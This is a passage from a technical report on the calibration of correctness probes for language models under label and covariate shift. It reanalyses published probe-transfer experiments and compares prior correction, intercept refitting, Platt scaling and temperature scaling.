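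A plausible shared cause is whether the model learned the relevant fact in training. Suppose the model learned the answers to 500 of the 700 source questions, and gets 94% of those right and 10% of the rest. Suppose the probe scores 95.2% of the learned questions and 11.9% of the others at 0.9, whether or not the answer is correct. These figures reproduce the source table. If the share of learned questions then drops from 71% to 36% and nothing else changes, accuracy falls to 40%.

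| Score on the source | Share right after the drop | Prior-corrected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.067 |

The true values lie roughly midway between the original scores and the corrected ones. This would be pure label shift if the model got every learned question right and every other question wrong, and pure covariate shift if you could tell perfectly from the score which questions the model had learned. Real probes are presumably somewhere in between, in which case a full prior correction lowers the scores too much and no correction leaves them too high.

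### What a wrong assumption costs

In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, Alejandro Moreo tested methods designed for covariate shift under label shift, and vice versa. To simulate covariate shift, he trained classifiers to separate positive from negative reviews in one dataset, then gradually replaced the test reviews with reviews from another. To simulate label shift, he drew test samples of 250 examples from each of ten tabular datasets, choosing the share of positives at random for each sample.

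One task was to estimate the share of positives in an unlabelled sample, which for a correctness probe would mean estimating the model's accuracy. The ranking of methods nearly reversed between covariate shift and label shift. TransCal, a calibration method designed for covariate shift, gave the best estimates under covariate shift but had the worst average rank of 13 methods under label shift. Three methods designed for label shift, including EM prior estimation, were among the best under label shift but tended to do worse under covariate shift than counting the examples the classifier labelled positive.

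For calibration, variants of the EM method had the best average ranks under label shift. For a logistic regression on a dataset with only 2.1% positives, the average squared calibration gap was 0.010 with EM and 0.140 with Platt scaling on source data, which ignores the shift. Under covariate shift, EM performed worse, but the methods designed for covariate shift did no better overall than Platt scaling on source data.

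These results are limited evidence about correctness probes. Half the reviews in each of the three datasets were positive, so the base rate hardly changed in the covariate-shift tests. The tests show that label-shift methods can report a change in the base rate when there is none, but they don't cover a case like the running example, where covariate shift lowers accuracy from 70% to 40%. P(positive | text) may also differ between the review datasets.

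One method, DoC, did fairly well on most tasks under both shifts. It learns to predict accuracy from average confidence and is fitted on artificial samples. These samples had varying shares of positives in the label-shift tests but were drawn at random in the covariate-shift tests, so DoC had some advance information about the shift. Moreo concedes that this may have helped, and concludes that users need to be fairly sure which shift they face before choosing a method.

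Specialists don't always agree on whether a shift is covariate shift or label shift. The developers of the calibration method Head2Tail call it a method for covariate shift, but it is meant for classifiers trained on one set of class proportions and used on another, which Moreo considers label shift. In *LaSCal*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues grouped Head2Tail with two other covariate-shift methods and tested all three under label shift on images and product reviews. Their own method, derived for label shift, did better than all three or matched the best of them.

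### Checks with a few graded answers

Label shift can sometimes be ruled out without grading any target answers. Under label shift, the mean target score has to lie between the source means for right and wrong answers, which are 0.843 and 0.367 in the running example. If only 1 in 7 of the harder questions scored 0.9, the mean would be 0.30, and label shift would require an accuracy of −14%. Since a negative accuracy is impossible, this rules out label shift unless sampling error explains the low mean. A mean inside the range doesn't confirm label shift, since the covariate-shift example has a mean of 0.40.

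With a probe that gives many different scores, the whole histogram of target scores must be a mixture of the two source histograms. Lipton and colleagues propose such a test, which reweights the source examples by the estimated change in class shares and checks whether they then match the target. A mismatch is informative, but a pass is weak evidence because the two bell curves of Garg and colleagues would pass under either shift.

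Even a few grades help much more. If 2 in 7 answers score 0.9 and the team grades 50 answers chosen at random, it should find about 20 right under covariate shift and three or four under label shift. That is enough to choose between the two, but not to exclude a third possibility such as misconceptions, so it is worth looking inside the sample as well. For a set on which the model is right 40% of the time, the two assumptions predict the following:

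| Quantity in the graded sample | Label shift | Covariate shift |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that score 0.9 | 92% | 64% |
| Wrong answers that score 0.9 | 24% | 5% |
| Accuracy of answers that score 0.9 | 72% | 90% |
| Accuracy of answers that score 0.2 | 7% | 20% |

The accuracy at each score matters most because it measures calibration directly. Among 50 graded answers that score 0.9, the team would expect 45 to be right under covariate shift and 36 under label shift, with a standard error of two or three answers. Among ten, it would expect nine or seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Grading equal numbers of answers at each score is efficient when the team can grade only a few, and it doesn't bias these accuracies, but it distorts the first two rows of the table unless the team reweights the sample to match how common each score is.

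The comparison is most useful in log-odds. Under label shift, a drop in accuracy from 70% to 40% should put the observed log-odds 1.25 below the probe's at both scores. If the gap is the same at both scores but isn't 1.25, as might happen after a change of format, shifting the intercept still corrects the scores, but the team has to estimate the shift from graded answers instead of calculating it from the base rate. In the misconception example, the gap is 1.99 at the high score and 0.83 at the low one, so no single shift can correct both.

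## What happens when probes are moved between datasets

As shown earlier, under pure label shift, a probe calibrated on one dataset becomes overconfident on datasets where the model is less accurate and underconfident on datasets where the model is more accurate. We can look for this pattern in published transfer experiments, in which researchers fit a probe on one dataset and apply it unchanged to another.

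The earlier formulas provide stricter checks. Under label shift, the mean target score is πₛ + (πₜ − πₛ)D. D normally lies between 0 and 1, so the mean falls between the source and target accuracies. Label shift also leaves AUROC unchanged and raises the ECE by at most the difference between the two accuracies, even if the probe was slightly miscalibrated to begin with. If the scores stay calibrated under covariate shift, their mean equals the target accuracy. A mean outside the range between the two accuracies therefore means that something else has changed.

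The sign of the calibration error is weak evidence about its cause when the model's accuracy is close to 0 or 1. If a model is right 5% of the time, the probe's mean score can be at most 0.05 too low but as much as 0.95 too high, so almost any large error will be overconfidence, whatever caused it.

### From trivia to arithmetic in 2022

In an early experiment of this kind, Kadavath and colleagues used TriviaQA to train both their predictor, the extra output introduced earlier, and the rest of a 52-billion-parameter language model. Unlike training an ordinary probe, this also changed the model's activations. They then applied the predictor to arithmetic, programming problems and Lambada, a story-completion task.

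On arithmetic, the predictor kept an AUROC of 0.928 but had a Brier score of 0.194. A calibrated predictor with the same AUROC would have a Brier score of about 0.11 if half the answers were right, and less at any other base rate. This assumes that the log-odds for right and wrong answers are normally distributed with equal variance. Under that assumption, a large part of the 0.194 came from miscalibration.

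Training on several tasks, including arithmetic, brought the Brier score on arithmetic down to 0.042. This is a big improvement, but the predictor's training data now showed how often the model gets arithmetic right and which problems it fails on. We therefore can't tell from this result whether varied training helps on a task that was left out.

On GSM8K the predictor was mostly underconfident, which base rates can't explain. The model solved few of these word problems, so a predictor that carried over the model's accuracy on TriviaQA should have been overconfident. The result is more striking because low accuracy leaves little room for underconfidence. This may be because long word problems resemble the trivia questions the model couldn't answer, but this is a guess.

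### Ranking can survive when calibration does not

Much of the later work can't settle the question because it measures only ranking. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues moved their projections from trivia to other question sets and compared AUROCs, since their scores weren't probabilities. Xi and colleagues point out that several well-known hidden-state studies, including those by Azaria and Mitchell, Burns and colleagues, and Orgad and colleagues, tested whether activations separate true from false statements or correct from incorrect answers, but not whether the probabilities were accurate. Ranking results are a poor substitute for calibration results. Xi and colleagues cite a comparison of 80 language models by Tao and colleagues, in which calibration and discrimination were almost uncorrelated.

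Zhang and colleagues fitted probes to the intermediate answers of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model, on two mathematics datasets and on KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic problems. They then applied each probe to the other datasets and to AIME. Each cell in the table below gives the AUROC they measured, followed by the ECE.

| Fitted on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
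| GSM8K | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | 0.67 / 0.07 |

Probes lost little ranking ability or calibration when moved between GSM8K and MATH. The KnowLogic probe ranked AIME answers slightly better than a probe fitted on AIME itself, with an AUROC of 0.81, but its ECE of 0.31 was the worst in the table. Someone choosing a probe for AIME by AUROC would therefore pick the one with the worst calibration. On KnowLogic, the GSM8K probe barely beat chance at ranking but had an ECE of only 0.10.

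Pure label shift can't explain most of these results, because it would leave each probe's AUROC unchanged across datasets. The KnowLogic probe's AUROC rises from 0.67 on its own dataset to 0.81 on AIME, and the GSM8K probe's falls from 0.82 to 0.69. AUROC stays close to constant only in the transfers between GSM8K and MATH, which also have little calibration error to explain.

The sign test is harder to apply here because ECE has no sign and the probes' scores don't reflect the training accuracy in the usual way. Most intermediate answers from a strong reasoning model are correct, so Zhang and colleagues multiplied the loss on correct answers by wα, where w is the ratio of wrong to correct answers in the training data and α is a setting they tuned. The weight w cancels the training odds, leaving scores with prior odds of α to 1. With α = 1, the built-in base rate is 50%, whatever the model's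 accuracy was. If base rates explain the miscalibration, such a probe should be overconfident wherever the target accuracy is below 50%, even if that accuracy is higher than the source accuracy.

### Forecasts and competition mathematics

In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues probed an 8-billion-parameter model trained to forecast news events. The model answered about 37% of the home test questions correctly, and the probe's ECE on them was 0.044. The probe's ECE was 0.064 on questions from a sports news source and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera. The model's stated confidence was less well calibrated on all three sets, with ECEs of 0.093, 0.089 and 0.178.

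The prompts changed along with the news source. Most of the home prompts include retrieved articles, but the sports prompts and those in one of the two Al Jazeera sets don't. This shortens the average prompt from about 2,900 tokens to about 600. It probably also lowers accuracy, because in the home data the model was right on 86% to 94% of questions when an article contained the answer, and on only 26% to 33% when none did. The missing articles could also easily affect a probe directly if it pools activations over a long stretch of text. Accuracy and the activations therefore change together, and we can't tell from an unsigned ECE of 0.140 which one mattered.

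Calibration can also fail when the dataset stays the same. Sarfati and colleagues compared ways of pooling the activations. Attention pooling, which learns how much weight to give each token, ranked forecasts about as well as the method they chose, but its scores were persistently too high. Both kinds of probe were trained on the same questions, with the same base rate.

The same team fitted a probe on 3,999 MATH questions and tested it on 145 problems from AIME and the easier AMC, with four attempts at each problem. For the ordinary Qwen3-8B model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.894 and an ECE of 0.083. For a version with extra training to state calibrated confidence, the AUROC was higher, at 0.929, but the probe's calibration was worse, with an ECE of 0.143.

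Both values are well below the 0.28 that Zhang and colleagues found when they moved a probe from MATH to AIME. Sarfati and colleagues didn't weight their loss by class, used a middle layer instead of the last one, and included the easier AMC problems. Any of these choices, or the choice of language model, could explain the difference.

### From trivia to harder factual questions

The most useful data come from Xi and colleagues, who report accuracy, AUROC, Brier score and ECE for every dataset. They fitted their probes on TriviaQA only and applied them to three other sets of short factual questions, with 1,000 questions per set and ten attempts per question. The last column in the table below is this report's calculation of the ECE that pure label shift would produce. It uses the formula |πₛ − πₜ| × (1 − D), with D estimated from the Brier score on TriviaQA.

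| Model and question set | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier | ECE | ECE under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen3-14B** | | | | | |
| TriviaQA (source) | 72.9% | 0.948 | 0.081 | 0.015 | – |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.826 | 0.177 | 0.078 | 0.12 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.913 | 0.097 | 0.014 | 0.19 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.6% | 0.704 | 0.076 | 0.075 | 0.27 |
| **Ministral-3-8B** | | | | | |
| TriviaQA (source) | 66.4% | 0.917 | 0.105 | 0.014 | – |
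| NQ-open | 37.0% | 0.816 | 0.188 | 0.108 | 0.14 |
| EntityQuestions | 20.7% | 0.909 | 0.091 | 0.024 | 0.22 |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 6.1% | 0.640 | 0.116 | 0.146 | 0.28 |

The clearest case is EntityQuestions, where Qwen3-14B's accuracy is 46 percentage points lower than on TriviaQA but the probe is equally well calibrated. Since its ECE is 0.014, the probe's mean score must be between 0.25 and 0.28, whereas under label shift it would have fallen only to 0.46. The activations on EntityQuestions must therefore differ from those on TriviaQA in a way that lowers the scores by about the right amount, as covariate shift predicts.

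It also fits the earlier finding that the probe mostly detects whether the model can answer the question. The Qwen probe's AUROC over all answers averaged 0.848 across the four question sets, but it was only 0.650 among different answers to the same question. If EntityQuestions simply contains more questions that the model can't answer, the probe can detect them and give them low scores.

The calibration errors also don't grow with the change in accuracy. For both models, accuracy falls less on NQ-open than on EntityQuestions, but the ECE on NQ-open is more than four times as high. NQ-open consists of real search queries, many of which have several defensible answers. If a reference list omits some of them, the grader will mark good answers wrong, and the probe will look overconfident. That would be a change in P(right | h), but it isn't known whether this explains the result.

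On SimpleQA-Verified, the mean probe score for Ministral must be too high. The model is right 6.1% of the time, so underconfident scores can contribute at most 0.061 to the ECE of 0.146, and overconfident scores must contribute at least 0.085. A base-rate explanation predicts an error in this direction, but the error is only about half as large as under label shift. Ranking also deteriorates badly, which label shift wouldn't cause. For Qwen3-14B, the ECE of 0.075 is too small to determine the direction of the error in this way.

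The results also depend on how Xi and colleagues chose the probes. They selected the Ministral probe in the table partly on validation questions from EntityQuestions and NQ-open. When they repeated the selection with TriviaQA alone, the ECE was 0.043 on EntityQuestions and 0.106 on NQ-open. For Qwen3-14B, both procedures produced the same probe.

That choice was partly lucky. For each model, the team found 40 probe configurations whose Brier scores on TriviaQA were within 0.005 of the best. Among the 40 for Qwen3-14B, the worst ECE was 0.079 on EntityQuestions, 0.164 on NQ-open and 0.132 on SimpleQA-Verified. The team couldn't have told these probes apart using source data, and all were trained on data with the same base rate. A small network with one hidden layer did about as well as the linear probe on TriviaQA, but its ECE on NQ-open was 0.039, compared with 0.079 for the linear probe.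 Good calibration on the source dataset therefore doesn't fully determine calibration on the target.

Even a change in sampling temperature can affect a probe's calibration. Raising the temperature makes a model's answers more varied. When the team applied probes fitted at a temperature of 0.6 to answers sampled at 1.5, the Qwen probe did as well as one fitted at 1.5, with an average ECE of 0.043 against 0.047. The Ministral probe did worse, with an ECE of 0.100, nearly twice the 0.054 of the probe fitted at 1.5.

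### From trivia to mathematics

The same Qwen probe did far worse on MATH-500, a sample of 500 MATH problems. Its AUROC was still 0.864, but its ECE was 0.398. Xi and colleagues attribute the error to the base rate, because they had fitted the scores at an accuracy of 73% and the model was right on 94.4% of the answers tested here. (They scored only the 70% of attempts in which the model wrote its own confidence in a readable format.)

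When 94.4% of answers are right, overconfident scores can add at most 0.056 to the ECE, so nearly all of the error is underconfidence.

The error is too large for label shift alone to explain. Accuracy rose by 0.215, so label shift could have raised the ECE from 0.015 to 0.23 at most, and with the probe's estimated D of 0.59, we would expect only about 0.09. The mean score is stronger evidence against label shift, which should have raised it from 0.73 to about 0.86. The ECE and the accuracy imply that it instead fell to between 0.55 and 0.66. Since scores fell while accuracy rose, the activations for mathematics must have moved towards the "wrong" side of the probe.

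A transfer between two multiple-choice sets shows a smaller version of the same problem. Xi and colleagues refitted the probe on MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and applied it to MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question instead of four. Accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 80.6%, but the ECE rose from 0.030 to 0.089. Label shift could have raised it to 0.061 at most. Either the new format or the new questions could explain the rest of the increase.

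Some answers in the MMLU experiment also resembled those in the earlier misconception example. The team asked each question with the options in four different orders. Where Qwen3-14B settled on the same wrong answer every time, the probe's mean score was 0.67, although only 4.4% of the individual answers were right. This doesn't prove that the probe was miscalibrated on MMLU, because the team selected these questions after seeing that the answers were wrong, and even a calibrated probe gives some wrong answers high scores. But the probe would be overconfident on a target set with many more such questions, and this would not be apparent from its scores.

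### A video probe with a mean score of 0.94

A probe on a video model, reported in October 2026, had a more extreme calibration error. It predicts whether the evidence needed has arrived in the video, not whether an answer is correct, but the same arithmetic applies. Positive examples made up 68.8% of the source data and 13.1% of the target data. On the target data, the AUROC was 0.748, the mean score was 0.94 and the ECE was 0.808. The ECE almost exactly equals the mean score minus the share of positives, so practically all of the error was overconfidence.

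The paper attributes this to the difference in base rates. That difference would produce an error of the right sign, but it can't produce these numbers on its own if the probe was calibrated on the source. The mean score would have been 0.688 on the source and lower on the target, because the target contains more negatives and these tend to get lower scores. Instead it rose to 0.94. The ECE would have been at most 0.557, the full difference in base rates, and would have reached that only if the probe couldn't rank answers at all.

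Replacing one base rate with the other lowers the log-odds of every score by 2.68. This would reduce a score of 0.94, which has log-odds of 2.75, to about 0.52. To reach 0.131, its log-odds would have to fall by 4.64. The mean of many scores doesn't transform exactly like a single score, so this comparison only roughly shows how much the base rate leaves unexplained.

Label shift could still be the only change if the probe was already badly overconfident on the source dataset, with a mean score of at least 0.94 when only 68.8% of the examples were positive. Otherwise, the activations themselves must have shifted towards the positive side. A roughly constant shift would preserve the ranking within the target set and explain why eight labelled videos were enough to repair the scores.

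### Separating the base rate from everything else

Moving a probe to another dataset changes the base rate of right answers, but it also changes the topics, the wording and often the prompt format. Even when the calibration error has the predicted sign, the experiment can't show how much of it comes from the base rate. Resampling can show this, because it changes the base rate without changing the distribution of activations among right answers or among wrong answers.

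Xi and colleagues have 10,000 graded answers from Qwen3-14B on each dataset, so they could run the experiment without generating new answers. On TriviaQA, they would keep all 2,710 wrong answers and a random 987 of the 7,290 right ones, which would lower accuracy to 26.7%, the level on EntityQuestions. On EntityQuestions, they would keep all 2,670 right answers and a random 993 of the 7,330 wrong ones, which would raise accuracy to 72.9%, the level on TriviaQA. They would then apply the original probe, unchanged, to the two full datasets and the two subsets.

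We can predict the results for these two datasets because the probe is close to calibrated on both as they stand.

| Answers | Accuracy | ECE | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, all | 72.9% | 0.015 (measured) | – |
| TriviaQA, resampled | 26.7% | 0.19 (predicted) | Overconfident |
| EntityQuestions, all | 26.7% | 0.014 (measured) | – |
| EntityQuestions, resampled | 72.9% | 0.23 (predicted) | Underconfident |

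Changing only the base rate should make the probe overconfident by about 0.19. Changing only the activations, by moving to EntityQuestions at the original accuracy, should make it underconfident by about 0.23. The real transfer makes both changes, and their effects almost cancel. A small ECE after a transfer therefore doesn't mean that the base rate had no effect.

Resampling would be most informative for transfers that failed. If a probe becomes calibrated when the target is resampled to match the source's accuracy, the base rate was the whole problem. Any remaining error must have another cause. On MATH-500, some error would remain. Lowering accuracy to 72.9% means dropping right answers, which tend to have higher scores, so the mean score would fall from its current value of at most 0.66, and the probe would be underconfident by at least 0.07. For the video probe, matching the source base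 rate would leave a mean score of at least 0.94 with 68.8% positives, so the probe would be overconfident by at least 0.25.

The method needs enough right and wrong answers from enough different questions. This is a problem for SimpleQA-Verified, where Qwen3-14B answered only 24.6% of questions correctly at least once in 32 attempts. A resampled set with high accuracy would depend on a small number of questions, many of them repeated. Confidence intervals should therefore come from resampling whole questions, not individual answers.

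A second experiment could test the effect of difficulty without changing the dataset or the format. With ten attempts at each TriviaQA question, a team could use five to sort the questions by how often the model gets them right, and measure calibration on the other five. If the same attempts were used for both, the answers being tested would have been selected partly by luck. If the probe stays calibrated on the hard questions, difficulty alone doesn't cause miscalibration, and the failures on other datasets are more likely to come from changes in topic or format.

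## Correcting scores when the target accuracy is known or sampled

If a team knows how often its model is right on the target questions, it can take the source base rate out of every score and put the target base rate in. This is prior correction, and it has four steps:

1. Convert the score p to log-odds, log(p/(1−p)).
2. Subtract the source log-odds, log(πₛ/(1−πₛ)).
3. Add the target log-odds, log(πₜ/(1−πₜ)).
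4. Convert the result back to a probability with σ.

In the running example, steps 2 and 3 together subtract 1.25 from the log-odds of every answer. As before, this turns a score of 0.9 into 0.72 and a score of 0.2 into 0.067, which are the true shares of right answers under label shift.

The correction is the same for every answer, so the team can apply it once by lowering the probe's intercept by 1.25. The weights and the ranking of the answers don't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.84.

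Saerens and colleagues write the correction without logarithms. They multiply p by πₜ/πₛ and 1−p by (1−πₜ)/(1−πₛ), then divide the first product by the sum of the two. For a score of 0.9 this is 0.514/(0.514 + 0.2), again 0.72. They tested the correction on artificial data, using a neural network trained on two equally common classes. When one class made up 10% of the test data, correcting with the true proportions raised the share of correct classifications from 90.1% to 94.0%. They drew the test sets class by class, which guaranteed label shift, and they did not measure calibration.

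Political scientists use the same correction so that they can collect less data. King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, discuss a dataset of 303,814 observations, each a pair of countries in a given year, of which only 1,042 were at war. They recommend collecting all the wars and a small random sample of the rest, then correcting for the artificial share of wars. The method requires random or complete sampling within each class. It also fails if the two samples differ in some other way, as when a researcher compares liver cancer patients from one hospital with a random sample of healthy Americans. A team that took its right answers from a trivia set and its wrong ones from an exam would make the same mistake, because the probe could learn to tell the two sources apart.

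The base rate to subtract is the one reflected in the scores. If the team used class weights or recalibrated the probe on other questions, that base rate is not the model's accuracy on the training set.

### Where the target accuracy comes from

A published benchmark result may be based on thousands of questions, so its sampling error is small. But it has to come from the same model, with the same prompt, settings and grader. For example, using GPT-OSS-20B's mathematics accuracy at its low reasoning setting to correct scores at its high setting would make every log-odds wrong by 0.58.

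The alternative is to grade a random sample of target answers. With n grades and a true accuracy of π, the standard error of the observed accuracy is √(π(1−π)/n), and in log-odds it is about 1/√(nπ(1−π)). Fifty grades at 40% accuracy give a standard error of 7 percentage points, or 0.29 in log-odds. Prior correction adds the estimated target log-odds to every answer's score, so an error in the estimate shifts all the corrected scores in the same direction.

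| Graded answers | Standard error of accuracy | Standard error in log-odds | 95% range for a corrected score of 0.72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.110 | 0.46 | 0.51–0.86 |
| 50 | 0.069 | 0.29 | 0.59–0.82 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.14 | 0.66–0.77 |
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.69–0.74 |

The same error matters less for scores near 0 or 1. With 50 grades, the 95% range for the lower score of 0.067 is only 0.04 to 0.11.

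Suppose the team accepts answers that are at least 80% likely to be right. None of the target answers qualify, but there is about a 6% chance that 26 or more of the 50 graded answers happen to be right, which would push the high score above 0.8 and lead the team to accept every answer with that score. As a precaution, the team can run the correction twice, with a low and a high estimate of the accuracy. Estimates one standard error below and above 40% give 0.66 and 0.77 for the high score. Zelig, a statistics package that includes King and Zeng's method, accepts a lower and an upper bound in place of a single value.

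Even a noisy correction is much better than none if label shift holds and the accuracy has really fallen this far. With 50 grades, correction would reduce the average ECE from 0.157 to about 0.03. But if the accuracy on the new questions were still 70%, the same procedure would raise the ECE from zero to about 0.03, because the team would be correcting for chance variation in its sample.

Small samples work badly when right answers are rare. At Qwen3-14B's 6.6% accuracy on SimpleQA-Verified, a sample of 50 graded answers has a 3% chance of including no right ones. The estimated log-odds would then be minus infinity, and prior correction would reduce every score to zero. *PROBE* (2026), a system for database searches in which a language model judges individual rows, has the same problem with rare matches. It samples by score to avoid using most of its labels on rows that almost certainly don't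 match, then weights each label by the inverse of the row's chance of selection. If it still finds no match, it uses an upper bound on how many there could be.

### Refitting the intercept

Prior correction uses only the number of right answers in the graded sample, not the answers' scores. The team could instead refit the intercept by keeping the weights fixed and choosing the constant c that gives the scores σ(log-odds + c) the lowest log loss on the graded target answers. The mean score on this sample then equals the sample's accuracy, just as the original fit made the two equal on its training data.

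Under label shift, c is −1.25 apart from sampling error, so the two methods agree. They differ when something else has changed. The next table shows the results of both methods on the earlier examples, along with Platt scaling, which fits a slope as well as an intercept. All results assume unlimited graded answers.

| Change in the target | ECE uncorrected | Prior correction | Refitted intercept | Platt scaling |
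|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label shift, accuracy 40% | 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Covariate shift, accuracy 40% | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| New format lowers every log-odds by 1.25, accuracy still 70% | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0 | 0 |
| Common misconceptions, accuracy 40% | 0.27 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0 |

Prior correction calculates the error from the two accuracies, so it is right only if the change in base rate caused all of the error. Refitting the intercept measures the difference between scores and grades, whatever caused it. After the change of format, the accuracies are equal, so prior correction changes nothing, but the scores are too low and refitting raises the intercept by 1.25. Under covariate shift, the mean score already equals the accuracy, so refitting doesn't change the scores.

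The refit assumes that the error in log-odds is the same at every score, which isn't true in the misconception example. There, the refit lowers every log-odds by 1.87 and gives 0.58 and 0.04, while the true shares are 0.55 and 0.10.

This flexibility reduces precision. Under label shift, the intercept refitted on 50 grades has a standard error of 0.39, compared with 0.29 for prior correction. The team would need 1.8 times as many grades for refitting to match the precision of prior correction.

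A team that already knows the target accuracy can get much of the benefit without grading any answers. It scores a large batch of target answers and shifts the intercept until the mean score equals the known accuracy. Under label shift, this gives the same result as prior correction, and it also removes a constant offset that has another cause. When its sample contains no matches, *PROBE* similarly fits the intercept so that the expected number of matches equals a target derived from the upper bound.

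The probe that Xi and colleagues fitted on TriviaQA was already well calibrated on EntityQuestions, where Qwen3-14B is right 26.7% of the time. Prior correction would make it underconfident there, because it would subtract 2.0 from every log-odds and turn a score of 0.5 into 0.12. On MATH-500, where the probe was badly underconfident, prior correction would turn 0.60 into 0.90 and remove much of the error, although the base rate wasn't the error's only cause. Matching the mean would leave the EntityQuestions scores nearly unchanged and raise the MATH-500 scores.

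### Adding a slope

Platt scaling replaces the log-odds z with az + b and fits a and b to the graded target answers. The answers keep the same order as long as a is positive. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied it to probabilities reported by language models, and no AUROC changed by more than 0.003. Those changes arose only because the paper fitted a and b separately for two halves of the data.

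A slope helps when scores are too extreme or not extreme enough. *MARS* (2026), which uses a logistic model to decide when to stop sampling answers, points out that the penalty on large weights pulls predictions towards 0.5. A slope above 1 can undo this. (If the penalty does not apply to the intercept, the pull is towards the base rate.) Scores are likely to be too extreme after a transfer that damages the ranking, as on SimpleQA-Verified. If a score carries less information than it did on the source, the gap between high and low scores is too large, and the slope has to be below 1.

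In the misconception example, Platt scaling finds a slope of 0.68 and removes the whole error, but two parameters can always fit a probe with only two scores. With many scores, Platt scaling assumes that one straight line relates the old log-odds to the right ones for every answer. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) proposes separate fits for clusters of similar examples, to avoid assuming that calibration errors are uniform across a task, but each cluster then needs its own labels.

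A sample can have too few labels even for a single fit. In the label-shift example, only 3.3% of target answers are both right and scored 0.2. About one in five samples of 50 answers would contain none of these, and Platt scaling without a penalty would then fit an extreme slope that maps the low score to zero. Prior correction and the refitted intercept avoid this problem because they estimate a single number from the right answers at both scores.

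Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by a number T. This changes the slope but not the intercept, so it can't remove a base-rate error. In the label-shift example, the high score's log-odds has to move towards zero and the low score's has to move away from it, and no single T does both. The T with the lowest log loss, 1.34, changes the scores to 0.84 and 0.26 and leaves the ECE almost unchanged at 0.156. Temperature scaling also can't move a score across 0.5, so it can't correct a score of 0.6 that should be 0.3.

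### How the corrections compare on real data

*Fear Is Not Always Fear* (2026) compared these methods on classifiers that detect emotions in text, transferred from one dataset to another. It measured the excess Brier score, which is the part of the error that the transfer causes.

| Correction | Mean excess Brier score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.112 |
| Prior correction from the label shares of the two datasets | 0.055 |
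| Refitted intercept | 0.031 |
| Platt scaling | 0.029 |

On average, prior correction removed half the error, and it helped in 28 of 30 cases. Refitting the intercept removed another fifth, which suggests a constant offset that the label shares don't explain. Refitting the slope as well, as Platt scaling does, removed almost no further error. The results varied widely between pairs of datasets. Refitting the intercept reduced the error from 0.172 to 0.008 for one pair, but only from 0.191 to 0.081 for another, where Platt scaling was no better.

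The number of labels needed also varied by target dataset. For one, about 50 random labels were nearly as good as the full set. A second needed more because its emotions were rare and small samples often contained no positives. For a third, the remaining error hardly depended on the number of labels.

There is less evidence for language models' own answers. *Pinocchio* (2026), a method that estimates a model's uncertainty without access to its activations, used about 100 labelled examples per model to fit Platt scaling, which reduced the ECE from 0.271 to 0.050. Platt scaling fits both a slope and an intercept, so this result doesn't show which was needed.

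Some probes are badly calibrated even when the base rate is the same in training and testing. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to tell true medical statements from false ones. Every set had equal numbers of each, so prior correction would leave the scores unchanged. Yet the mean ECE over four models and four writing styles was 0.341, and Platt scaling reduced it to 0.135. Mishra and colleagues treat the remaining error as a sign of poor calibration, but they had only about 100 statements to measure it on in each case. With ten bins and so few statements, even a perfectly calibrated probe would have an ECE of around 0.1.

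### Eight labelled videos

The most detailed example of a correction is for the video probe with a mean score of 0.94. In *Have I Seen Enough?*, Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026) kept the probe's weights and layer fixed and refitted only the intercept on eight randomly chosen target videos. They measured accuracy on the remaining videos and repeated the draw 200 times. The difference in base rates explains only part of this probe's error, so the refit also had to correct a large offset with another cause.

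Ben-Ami and colleagues refit the threshold in twelve settings. In seven, positives made up between 13% and 29% of the data, and the original threshold was on average 23 percentage points less accurate than the best possible one. Refitting on eight videos closed 92.7% of that gap. In the other five settings, half the examples were positive and the gap was 0.8 points. Refitting slightly lowered accuracy there, because there was almost nothing to correct and it added sampling error. They point out that a user has to know the target's base rate to tell which case applies.

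Using eight videos also requires more than eight labels. The first target set below has 3,913 labelled windows from 42 videos, so eight videos contain roughly 750 windows. Someone has to annotate them all, even though they provide far less information than 750 independent labels because windows from the same video are alike.

The repair was worth less than the 92.7% suggests. The table gives accuracy in four of the seven settings with changed base rates.

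| Target set | Share of positives | Original threshold | Refitted intercept | Ideal threshold | Always "not ready" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OVO-Bench | 13.1% | 13.8% | 86.5% | 86.8% | 86.9% |
| Fine-grained Action | 27.3% | 57.6% | 72.8% | 73.1% | 72.7% |
| NExT-GQA | 19.7% | 67.4% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 80.3% |
| ActivityNet | 18.5% | 47.2% | 81.0% | 81.5% | 81.5% |

Across all seven, even an ideal threshold beat always answering "not ready" by at most 2.8 points. On OVO-Bench it did slightly worse. That presumably reflects how the team calculated the figure, because a threshold set above every score would always answer "not ready" and so match that baseline exactly.

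This is mostly due to the base rate. With 13.1% positives, answering "ready" improves accuracy only if the likelihood ratio is above 6.7, and few scores are that informative. The high score in the running example has a ratio of 3.86, so at that base rate its corrected value would be 0.37 and the probe would never predict "right" either. Correct probabilities could still be useful when a missed positive is worse than a false alarm, but accuracy at a single threshold doesn't measure that benefit.

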